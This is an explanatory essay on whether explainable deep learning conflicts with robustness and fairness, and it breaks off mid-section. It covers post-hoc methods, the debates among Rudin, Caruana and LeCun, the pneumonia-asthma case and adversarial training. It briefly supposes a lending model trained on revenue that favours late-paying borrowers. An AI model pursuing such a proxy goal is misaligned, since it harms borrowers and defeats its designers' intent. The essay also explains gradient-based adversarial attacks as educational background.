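# Does requiring explainable deep learning compete with making it robust and fair?

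## Why is explainability set against robustness and fairness?

Research on explainable artificial intelligence tries to give people a usable account of why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of this work concerns deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind current image recognition and language models, because deep-learning systems give answers without reasons that a person can read. Since about 2017, several prominent researchers have argued that the effort is misplaced, and that engineers and regulators should test whether a system performs reliably and treats people fairly rather than insist on an account of its inner workings. Other researchers reply that tests miss faults that a readable account would reveal.

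Suppose a bank uses a deep network to decide on personal loans. An applicant sends in her income, debts, payment history and a few dozen other facts. The network returns 0.36, its estimate of the probability that she will repay. The bank lends only above 0.50, so it refuses her, and she asks why.

### Why a deep network gives no readable reasons

Some older programs could have given her an answer. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, used hand-written rules and could list the ones behind a given diagnosis. A deep network has no hand-written rules. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result goes to the next layer, and the last layer produces the score. To train the network, engineers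 run it on many past loans, compare its scores with what the borrowers did, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this until the errors stop shrinking.

The bank could print every weight and every multiplication behind the 0.36. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, count such a complete mathematical account as explainability in the strictest sense, but add that people can hardly interpret one when the network has millions of parameters. The intermediate values are hard to interpret because each layer turns the application into a long list of numbers, and no single number need correspond to anything a loan officer has a word for. Something like "debt relative to income" may be spread over two hundred units, each of which also responds to other things. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains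 that networks are called "black boxes" because the features they learn are hard to interpret, even though anyone with access can inspect their structure. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the computations inside a trained network.

Weld and Bansal (2018) observe in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that AI decisions depend on context and often rest on thousands or millions of factors, which makes such systems hard to test as well as hard to understand. A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. A bank's engineers may fully understand a scoring formula that a rejected applicant never gets to see.

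### What people ask of the decision

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. A printout of the system's multiplications falls short because people can't use it, and so does a soothing letter that gives the wrong reason, because it is false. Researchers have never agreed on a vocabulary, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists seventeen terms, including "transparency" and "intelligibility", that they use interchangeably and often without definition. The paper defines explainability as insights that lead to understanding. Understanding depends on the audience, so an account that satisfies an engineer may not help a borrower.

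*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, proposes a more practical standard for the content of an explanation. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions. What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different cases get the same one?

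Robustness is a separate demand that a system keep behaving correctly when someone alters its inputs or when conditions change. The bank's network may have been trained on data from boom years and then used in a recession. A broker may discover that splitting one debt into two on the form raises the score. To counter deliberate manipulation, engineers often use adversarial training, in which they train the model on inputs they have altered to make it fail.

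Group fairness means similar decision rates or error rates across groups of people, and a system can meet one measure of it while failing another. For example, a bank that approves 60% of men and 45% of women fails demographic parity, which compares approval rates among all applicants. The same bank could satisfy equality of opportunity, which compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, if repayment rates differed between the men and women who applied.

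Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers and the people affected intend. A lending network can predict very well and still be misaligned. If the bank trained it to raise revenue per customer, it might favour borrowers who fall behind and pay late fees, which neither the directors nor the borrowers intended.

Finally, accountability is the duty of the bank, not the network, to answer to someone who can judge its conduct and impose consequences, such as a court or a financial regulator. The bank can present an explanation, and it can also present the record of an outcome test, which evaluates the system by its results over many cases without looking inside it.

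### How the main kinds of explanation work

The bank could avoid the black box by using an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow its working directly. It could use a points table that adds points for income, subtracts points for each missed payment, and grants a loan to anyone above a fixed total. It could also use a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "lend" or "refuse". The calculation itself is then the reason for a refusal. This works only while the model stays small, since most readers can't follow a tree with hundreds of branches. Sokol and Flach also cite work by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training misread even a tree drawn as a diagram, because they assumed the first question was the most important.

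A bank that keeps its deep network needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) treats readable models and post-hoc explanations as competing ideas of interpretability. He also questions the common claim that linear models (weighted sums, like the points table) are interpretable and deep networks are not.

Many post-hoc methods are feature attributions, which score each input for its contribution to one output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, does this by approximating the network around a single case with a simple formula, usually a weighted sum. The software generates many variations of the application, such as one with a slightly higher income or one fewer debt, and runs each through the network. It then fits the formula to the resulting scores, counting the variations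 closest to the real application most heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. They might show that, for applicants much like this one, a missed payment lowers the score more than anything else. Because the variations are random, two runs can give somewhat different explanations.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If *v*(*S*) is the expected score given only the facts in a set *S*, then the attribution of fact *i* is *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), averaged over every order in which one can add the facts, where *S* is the set of facts that come before *i*. Suppose only two facts matter in the loan case, income and one missed payment, and the average applicant scores 0.60. The expected score is 0.50 given only her income, 0.52 given only the missed payment, and 0.36, her actual score, given both.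 Income therefore lowers the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.16 if it comes second, an average of 0.13. The missed payment lowers it by 0.08 or 0.14, an average of 0.11. Together they lower the score by 0.24, which is the gap between the average applicant's score and hers. With dozens of facts there are too many orders to go through, so the software generally has to estimate the attributions.

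A saliency map is an attribution for images. In the simplest version, the software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the picture accordingly. If the bank's network read scanned payslips, the map might highlight the salary figure or a stamp in the corner. A highlighted stamp could be a sign that the network had learned the wrong cue, as happened with an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but turned out to be responding to a copyright tag on the horse pictures.

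Unlike these scores, a counterfactual explanation shows the applicant what would have got her the loan, by stating what change in the input would have changed the decision. Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* gives the general form, in which a score came about because certain variables had certain values, and other values would have led to another score. Software searches for the smallest change to the application that lifts the score over the threshold, and reports, say, that the bank would have lent with an income of 34,000 instead of 30,000. Sokol and Flach describe such statements as the gold standard in the field, because people tend to explain by contrast. They also list the ways such statements can go wrong. It is useless to tell a borrower that she would have succeeded had she been ten years younger. The statement also describes the model's decision boundary rather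 than a cause in the world. If she changes jobs to earn the extra 4,000, her short time with the new employer may bring the score back down.

Any post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it may not closely match what the model computes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose testing this by treating the explanation as a rule that makes its own predictions, and comparing them with the network's output on the application and on slightly altered copies of it. The share of matches measures faithfulness, and a regulator could require explanations to be faithful in a stated proportion of cases instead of all of them.

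### How the dispute began

By then, the case for explanation had official backing. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, announced a programme to make AI systems explainable without losing much of their performance. European lawyers were arguing over whether new data-protection rules contained a right to an explanation. In February 2017 Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research presented *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) at a scientific meeting in Boston. He wrote in the abstract that black-box models could be dangerous in medicine despite their high accuracy, because nobody yet understood them.

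Peter Norvig, then research director at Google, made a different argument later that year in a talk at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, which Computerworld reported in *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. Norvig said psychologists have found that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that the explanation may not be the true one. Machine learning could have the same problem, he said, if a second system is trained to explain the first one's answers. He gave the example of a loan applicant who is told he was refused for lack of collateral. That may be true, or the real reason may be the colour of his skin, and he cannot tell which from the explanation. Someone who examines the decisions across a wide variety of cases can see the bias. Norvig called explanations good to have, but wanted other checks as well.

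His example is a good one, but it helps the applicant less than it seems to. In a report written a few months later, Doshi-Velez and colleagues agree that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate, but add that aggregate evidence cannot settle blame or innocence in a particular decision. Showing that the bank disfavours a group does not establish that it wronged this applicant. The report also describes a procedure that sits between the two positions, which is to rerun the application with only the applicant's race changed and see whether the decision changes. This tests outputs and also answers the question "would changing this factor have changed the decision?" However, the report points out that a network can reconstruct race or sex from other data, such as shopping patterns, so altering or deleting the one field may prove little.

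On 7 December 2017, researchers debated whether machine learning needs interpretability at a symposium of the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Long Beach, California. The official listing is NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCun, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the symposium's proceedings by Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017), lists Caruana and Simard among the organisers. LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that machine learning does not need interpretability. According to people who followed the debate, he compared AI systems to medicines, arguing that testing is what counts in the end. Drug companies test in stages and stop a trial that harms too many patients, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana answered that faults in the testing itself may come to light only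 when someone can read the model, and cited a model for pneumonia patients that had learned a dangerous rule about asthma. LeCun conceded that one must test carefully.

This argument relies heavily on the drug comparison, which favours testing only where the tests resemble real use. A clinical trial has a control group and a protocol fixed in advance, but a bank's records have neither. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its data are thinnest on the cases that would reveal wrongful refusals. Caruana kept to his position the following year in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, where he wrote that the users of a medical model need to be able to understand, validate, edit and eventually trust it.

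David Weinberger, a technology writer and senior researcher at the Berkman Klein Center, published an op-ed in Wired in January 2018, which the centre's page lists as *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018). Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* quotes his reasoning from a longer version. People limit the number of variables in the models they construct so that human intellects can handle them. Machine-learning models can work without that limit, and some of them "cannot be reduced enough for humans to understand". By this reasoning, requiring a readable account means requiring a simpler and worse model. Weinberger wanted the public to argue instead about what a system should optimise for, such as whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety. People can settle such questions by regulation without knowing how a network works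 inside, he argued, and can then hold companies to the result.

Weinberger had also been a member of the group behind the Berkman Klein report, published two months earlier, which recommended holding AI systems, for the present, to a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans. The report is closer to his op-ed than it looks. It calls for an account of how particular factors affected a particular outcome, which can often be found by varying the inputs, and it too warns that requiring explanations could lead developers to reject a better system. The op-ed objects to simplifying a model until a person can follow it. Much of the later debate conflates these two demands.

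Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning who was then also at Google, took up the argument in a Wired interview at the end of 2018. Sokol and Flach cite the interview for the claim that regulators should not expect deep networks to be explainable and should judge them only on how they perform in real life. They trace the claim to the same observation Norvig had made, that human justifications are stories composed afterwards for an audience. They add a parallel from criminal law, which punishes acts but not thoughts.

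Few in the field accepted this, according to Sokol and Flach, and eight experts replied in a single article that same year. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies how people explain things to each other, objected that the demand for explanation comes from concerns about ethics and trust, not from regulators, and that a good test score does not address those concerns. The comparison with people is also weaker than it sounds. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that engineers can design an AI system to store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly, and can replay a decision as often as they like, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Norvig's worry still applies, however, when the explanation comes from a second system that has only learned to produce plausible explanations.

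The debate has outlasted the systems that started it. Weinberger extended his case in *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023). In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues were still responding to experts who doubt that explanation methods are reliable enough for medical guidelines.

### Three senses of "compete"

People disagree partly because they have different conflicts in mind. Explainability can compete with robustness and fairness for effort, in the design of the model, or in oversight, and evidence about one of these conflicts is of little use in judging the others. For example, a bank might find that a readable model would be just as accurate but still lack the staff to build one.

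Explainability may compete with robustness and fairness for people and money. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that explaining takes time: a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, but she would see fewer patients. They fear that a general duty to explain would weigh most on small companies. For software, much of the work of explaining comes early, because engineers must decide in advance to store the data from each decision and to teach the system the terms in which people will want their answers. If the bank has ten engineers and four of them work on refusal letters, six remain to check the network against a recession or compare its error rates between groups. Whether work on explanations comes at the expense of those checks is an empirical question about budgets and research fields. Work on explanations could also help with the checks, if an engineer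 who is preparing them comes across the stamp on the payslip.

Two properties conflict in the design sense when more of one in the model means less of the other, however much anyone spends. The usual claim is that explainability reduces accuracy. DARPA's announcement illustrated this with a graph that Sokol and Flach call fictitious, since it had neither a scale nor data behind it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, stating as a theorem that no regulation can secure unrestricted capability, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error in those explanations all at once. Neither claim is about robustness or fairness. Sanderson and colleagues catalogued ten interactions between desirable properties of AI systems. They pair explainability with accuracy and with transparency, and accuracy with robustness and with fairness, but they do not pair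 explainability with robustness or fairness. Explainability might therefore conflict with robustness or fairness through accuracy, or directly in a way the catalogue lacks, or the properties might even support each other.

Regulators, courts and refused applicants have limited time, so if they accept one kind of evidence about a system, they may not ask for another. Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish explanation, statistical evidence about overall performance, and mathematical guarantees, which exist only for problems that one can specify completely. In their view, statistics suit problems where people can define a good outcome in advance and accept waiting for some bad ones to occur, while explanation suits problems where the goal is unclear or the inputs may be wrong. If a bank gives every applicant a clear reason for its decision, a satisfied regulator may never ask for approval rates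 by group. Excellent approval rates, in turn, may lead a bank to see no need to tell an applicant that it confused her payment history with someone else's.

Who supplies the evidence also matters. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, who distinguished cooperative settings, where both sides want the most accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, where the party giving the explanation has other interests. A bank that must explain why it refused a loan is in an adversarial setting. Statistical evidence has the same problem, because the bank also holds the lending records. A regulator can compare approval rates by ethnicity only if somebody has recorded ethnicity, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that the law must allow companies to collect such data but forbid them to use it for anything except this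 check.

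## Must a model lose accuracy to be explainable?

In objecting to mandatory explanations, Weinberger assumes that a model people can follow is less accurate. If he is right, a bank that replaced its deep network with a points table would refuse more applicants who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* gives this trade-off as the first of two reasons why explainability is not an easy solution for governments that use algorithms.

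*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) describes the trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. The usual argument starts with large networks, which have produced most of the breakthroughs in recognising images, speech and text but are hard to interpret, partly because their inputs interact. A missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same amount in a points table, but in a network its effect can depend on the applicant's income, other debts and everything else on the form.

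There is also a logical argument that making a model explainable can reduce its accuracy. To get a readable model, engineers rule out most of the formulas they could have used, and the best formula in a restricted set can at most equal the best one overall. This doesn't settle whether they lose any accuracy, or how much. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, includes a diagram of the trade-off but also warns that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate. Complexity helps when the true relationship is complicated and there is enough data to reveal it. With too little data, a flexible model may memorise chance patterns.

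### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is the best-known attack on that idea. Her claim is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests. When such data are well prepared, she writes, deep networks often do no better than a short list of rules or logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

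One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules that a computer learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors. The comparison reflects badly on COMPAS but provides little evidence about deep learning. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it.

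Rudin's credit example is closer to the bank's situation. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable models and the explained black boxes performed equally well.

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models nearly as accurate as the best one, to explain why simple models are so often as accurate as complex ones. If *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f*, *L*\* is the lowest error anyone has achieved, and ε is the extra error one will tolerate, the set contains every *f* with *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε. Suppose the bank's best model misjudges 12% of loans and the directors would accept 13%. The bank has only a limited set of past loans to test models on, so it can't distinguish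 sharply between them, and many different ones may fall within that margin. The more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is short enough to read.

"Equally accurate" here means accurate to within ε, which allows a small loss of accuracy. Rudin's method of searching for simple models allows one too. It minimises the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus λ times the model's size, so with λ = 0.01 it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The method may therefore deliberately give up a little accuracy on the training data to keep the model simple. Rudin claims that the loss is negligible on most tabular problems.

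Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. If the explanation always matched the network, the bank could discard the network and use the explanation. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the network on 90% of applications, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and no applicant can tell whether theirs is wrong. An explanation can also reproduce the network's outputs while relying on different inputs. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows saliency maps of one photograph in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

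Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in the Minnesota Law Review, agree with her about post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". Unlike her, they think an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that people should face that loss openly.

### The reply from Crook and colleagues

Crook and colleagues share Rudin's view that high-stakes decisions justify extra work on explainability, but find her account incomplete and misleading. They point out that the Rashomon argument assumes that the sets are usually large and that large sets contain simple models, and that she proves neither. The accurate decision trees in a set may also be too big to read. Even if a good simple model exists, nobody may be able to find it, because no known method always finds the best possible decision tree quickly. Rudin concedes that this is generally difficult, though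 her group's software found the best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute.

On post-hoc explanations, they reply that methods which use a network's internal structure can be more faithful than Rudin suggests. They cite a test by Adebayo and colleagues in which some saliency methods were sensitive to what the network had learned and others were not. They add that an incomplete explanation may be enough to expose a fault. However, such explanations are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A saliency map that highlights a copyright tag is good evidence of a problem, but if the map doesn't highlight the tag, the tag may still have had a smaller influence, because saliency maps show only the most important features.

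Their most useful addition is to account for the time engineers have. Building an accurate readable model can take experts weeks of choosing and redefining inputs, so a fair comparison with a black box would give a second team the same weeks to investigate and explain the network. In a fixed amount of time, engineers may have to choose between performance and explainability, but with more time they may improve both. Rudin's own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid is consistent with this. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again, which took a lot of labour.

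Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train. On yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance on which to choose, so an engineer has to try several. The study didn't test black-box models, so its results don't show whether interpretable models lose accuracy.

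### The pneumonia study

The asthma example that Caruana used against LeCun in 2017 comes from a mid-1990s project. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and repeats the exercise with a newer kind of readable model.

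Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions in the original project. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on another the network led by only about 0.02. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

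The reason was a rule that a separate, readable program had learned from one of the datasets: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to treat asthmatics as outpatients would have taken away the care that was saving them. The researchers were sure that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it contained.

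Testing the network on held-out data (records kept back from training) would not have exposed the error. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals, where asthmatics had gone to intensive care and survived more often, so predicting low risk for them would have been correct and raised the network's score. Such a test measures how well a model estimates P(death | patient's facts, usual care). The hospital needs P(death | patient's facts, sent home), and its records contain few asthmatics who were sent home. More records from the same hospitals would show the same misleading pattern. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have revealed the error, but it would have put patients at risk.

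For the 2015 study the researchers used a generalised additive model. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, but an additive model gives each one a curve, so that risk can stay flat until the age of 50 and then climb. The prediction is

log-odds of death = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆),

where each *x* is one of 46 facts about the patient and each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at. An extended version adds ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. A typical patient has log-odds of about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being over 85 adds roughly 0.35, which raises the risk to almost 14% if nothing else changes.

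The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. Logistic regression scored an AUC of 0.843, the additive model 0.854 and the version with pairs 0.857. Two black-box methods that combine many small models, random forests and LogitBoost, scored 0.846 and 0.849. The researchers give no exact score for the old network, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it near 0.86, level with the best additive model. Part of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression came from finer data. When Caruana and colleagues gave it the coarse ranges that doctors had drawn up for the older method, such as "age 40 to 54", its AUC fell by about 0.01.

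The asthma pattern reappeared, this time as a graph that doctors could delete or redraw. Two more graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patterns also reflect earlier or more aggressive care. The rule-learning program of the 1990s had missed the chest-pain pattern. In 2017 Caruana said he believed the old network had learned it. If so, it went unnoticed for about twenty years.

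The study is good evidence that a readable model can expose faults in the data that a test score doesn't reveal. But recognizing that the graph was wrong still required knowing that asthma is dangerous, and a wrong graph that looked plausible might have gone unnoticed. Someone who already suspected a problem with how the model treated asthma could also have checked the black box by changing that one entry and watching the prediction. Reading the model helps most with faults that nobody has thought to test for.

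### Comparisons on tabular data

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested the trade-off on two public policy problems. The first was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could choose which to inspect. The researchers trained three black boxes, each a large collection of decision trees, and four readable models. They assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of the students and the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. They therefore measured both overall accuracy and precision in the top quarter, which is the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases with the highest scores.

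The table puts their results next to those of Caruana and colleagues, who also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Task | Measure | Best readable model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | AUC | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Return to hospital | AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Student failure | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Student failure | Precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
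| House price | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| House price | Precision in top quarter | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The readable models roughly match the black boxes on everything except the last line. There, of every 100 houses flagged, the black box flagged 85 correctly and the best readable model 78. Their overall accuracy differed by only 0.01, so whether a readable model performs as well as a black box depends on the measure. The student data also contained a flaw that made the task easier for every model, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

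Some of these models are readable only in a limited sense. The additive model for hospital returns has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrate it with the six that mattered most for each of three patients. Bell and colleagues tested whether people understood the models by giving 168 people who worked in schools and 168 from the property business one black box and one readable model each. Participants had to predict the model's output for a student or a house and name its most important input. On average they did as well with the black boxes, and they found the readable models more confusing. Some misunderstood the question about the most important input, which makes that result less reliable. Predicting a model's output is also different from spotting something like the asthma rule. Still, the experiment shows that engineers can't assume people will understand a model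 just because its type is simple.

Later work on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that engineers must often trade accuracy for intelligibility, but in 2022 Caruana told an audience that this was no longer true of tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) systematically compared interpretable models, mainly additive ones. Billa and colleagues consider the results strong evidence against the trade-off, though limited to a narrow range of models. Much of this evidence comes from people who build interpretable models, including Rudin and Caruana. Mathias Kraus, who worked on the Kruschel study, also developed one of the two additive methods that performed best in it. Billa and colleagues warn that researchers who introduce a new model can unintentionally bias a comparison towards it.

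### Images, text and language models

Readable models suit tabular data because people have already decided what each column means. A photograph, by contrast, is a grid of brightness values. No single pixel means anything by itself, and a rule about one pixel fails when the object in the photograph moves. Rudin accepts that a short formula over pixels makes no sense.

Engineers tried for decades to define useful features of images and sentences by hand. Deep networks that learned their own features outperformed these efforts, even in language, which nearly everyone understands without effort. Crook and colleagues conclude that people often know what matters in such a task but cannot express it in a form a computer can use. They regard large language models as the clearest case. These models began to write coherent text as engineers added parameters, probably because larger networks could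 learn dependencies too subtle to state simply. These past failures don't prove that no readable model would work, but neither Rudin in 2018 nor Crook and colleagues in 2023 could name one that came close to a large language model.

An image classifier that Rudin developed with Chen, Li and others comes closest to showing that a model can be explainable without losing accuracy. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to decide on the species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes from which her group derived them. The model computes its answer from these comparisons, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. But the comparisons take place in a final layer on top of an ordinary deep network, which has learned what counts as similar,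 so a birdwatcher can see that the model matched two throats but not why it scored them as similar.

So the trade-off is real for images, text and speech, but usually small or absent for carefully prepared tabular data. The bank's application form provides tabular data, so a readable model would probably lose little accuracy. If the bank also accepts photographs of payslips, it could use a deep network to read the salary, let the applicant check the figure, and then use a points table to make the decision.

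Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce black-box models to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. This would replace the general argument with a measurement for each task. But the measurement would depend on how much effort the organisation put into building the alternative, and a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to try hard.

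## Does making a network robust make it easier to explain?

The bank may have no readable model that is accurate enough for scans and photographs, in which case it has to keep a deep network and rely on post-hoc explanations. An applicant could also commit fraud by changing the pixels of a scanned payslip by amounts too small to see, so that the network reads a higher salary. If training the network to resist such fraud also made it easier to explain, explainability and robustness would support each other inside the model. There is good evidence that this happens in image classifiers, usually with some loss of accuracy, but there is also evidence that the explanations are less reliable than they look.

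### Attacks and saliency maps use the same slopes

The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each input value. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when only that value changes. The simplest saliency map is a picture of these slopes, in which the pixels with the steepest slopes are brightest.

An attacker can use the same list. Suppose he may change each pixel by at most ε. For small changes δ, the score *f* behaves almost like a weighted sum:

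*f*(*x* + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Σ δᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

To lower the score as far as possible, an attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction lowers it. The score then falls by about ε × Σ|∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|, which is ε times the total brightness of the saliency map. A network with a hundred thousand tiny slopes can therefore be easy to fool even though no single pixel matters much. Its map looks like noise because the slopes are spread over the whole picture.

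Adversarial training chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ],

where *y* is the correct answer, *L* is the error on one example and E is the average over the training data. The software alternates between two steps. It first searches for the small change δ that makes the network's error on an image as large as possible, usually by following the gradient in a series of short moves. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. Nothing in this objective refers to explanation.

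### One strong input and a hundred weak ones

In a linear model the approximation above is exact, and the slopes are the weights. Suppose the bank's formula has one input of weight 3 and a hundred inputs of weight 0.1, and the bank lends when the score is above zero. If an applicant scores 2 and every input shifts by 0.25 in the unfavourable direction, her score falls by 0.25 × (3 + 100 × 0.1) = 3.25, and the bank refuses her. The weak inputs account for 2.5 of that fall. If the bank deletes them and her score is still 2, the same shift lowers her score by only 0.75, and she gets the loan.

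The shorter formula is more robust and easier to explain, because it uses only one input. But the bank loses the accuracy that the weak inputs supplied, which can be a lot. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analyse a case with one strong input that indicates the right answer 95% of the time and many weak ones that are each barely better than a coin toss. Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs, each leaning towards the right answer by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points the wrong way about once in 740 cases, and a model that uses it is almost perfect. But if someone shifts every weak input by 0.06 towards the wrong answer, the mean leans 0.03 the wrong way and the model is almost always wrong.

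Adversarial training gives the weak inputs in this example zero weight, and the resulting model is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19% of the time under attack. More data wouldn't remove this trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the inputs themselves.

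For linear models, Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training adds a penalty of ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 13 for the bank's long formula and 3 for the short one. Statisticians have long used the same kind of penalty, known as the lasso, to get a formula with few terms.

The penalty takes this form only if the attacker faces a separate limit on each input, so that he can change all hundred weak inputs by the full amount allowed. Deleting the weak inputs then raises the smallest change that overturns a score of 2 from 0.15 to 0.67. If the limit instead applies to the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, deleting them hardly helps, because the smallest successful change rises only from 2/√(3² + 100 × 0.1²) = 0.63 to 2/3 = 0.67.

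### The first experiments on networks

A network's slopes differ from one image to the next, so the network may not behave like the formula. Ross and Doshi-Velez ran one of the early tests in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained networks to minimise the usual error plus λ times the sum of the squared slopes of that error, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The method dates from a 1992 paper by Drucker and LeCun.

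On images of digits, letters and house numbers, the penalised networks resisted attacks that Ross and Doshi-Velez had built to fool other networks. Attacks aimed at the penalised networks still worked. Their saliency maps looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, but the researchers made no quantitative claim about this.

The researchers ran a pilot study with 11 people, who looked at altered images and said which digits a reasonable classifier might see in them. For handwritten digits, people found the mistake reasonable in 42% of the images that had fooled the penalised network and 26% of those that had fooled a normal one. For house numbers, the figures were 82% and 63%. The p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, so chance could account for the differences. They also counted a mistake as reasonable when people found the image unrecognisable, which makes the result harder to interpret.

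Ross and Doshi-Velez also criticise the usual remedy for a noisy map, which is to average the slopes over many slightly different copies of the image. Averaging gives a cleaner map, but it may hide the network's real sensitivity to the background. If engineers instead train the network to have smaller slopes, the network itself changes, and the cleaner map describes it accurately.

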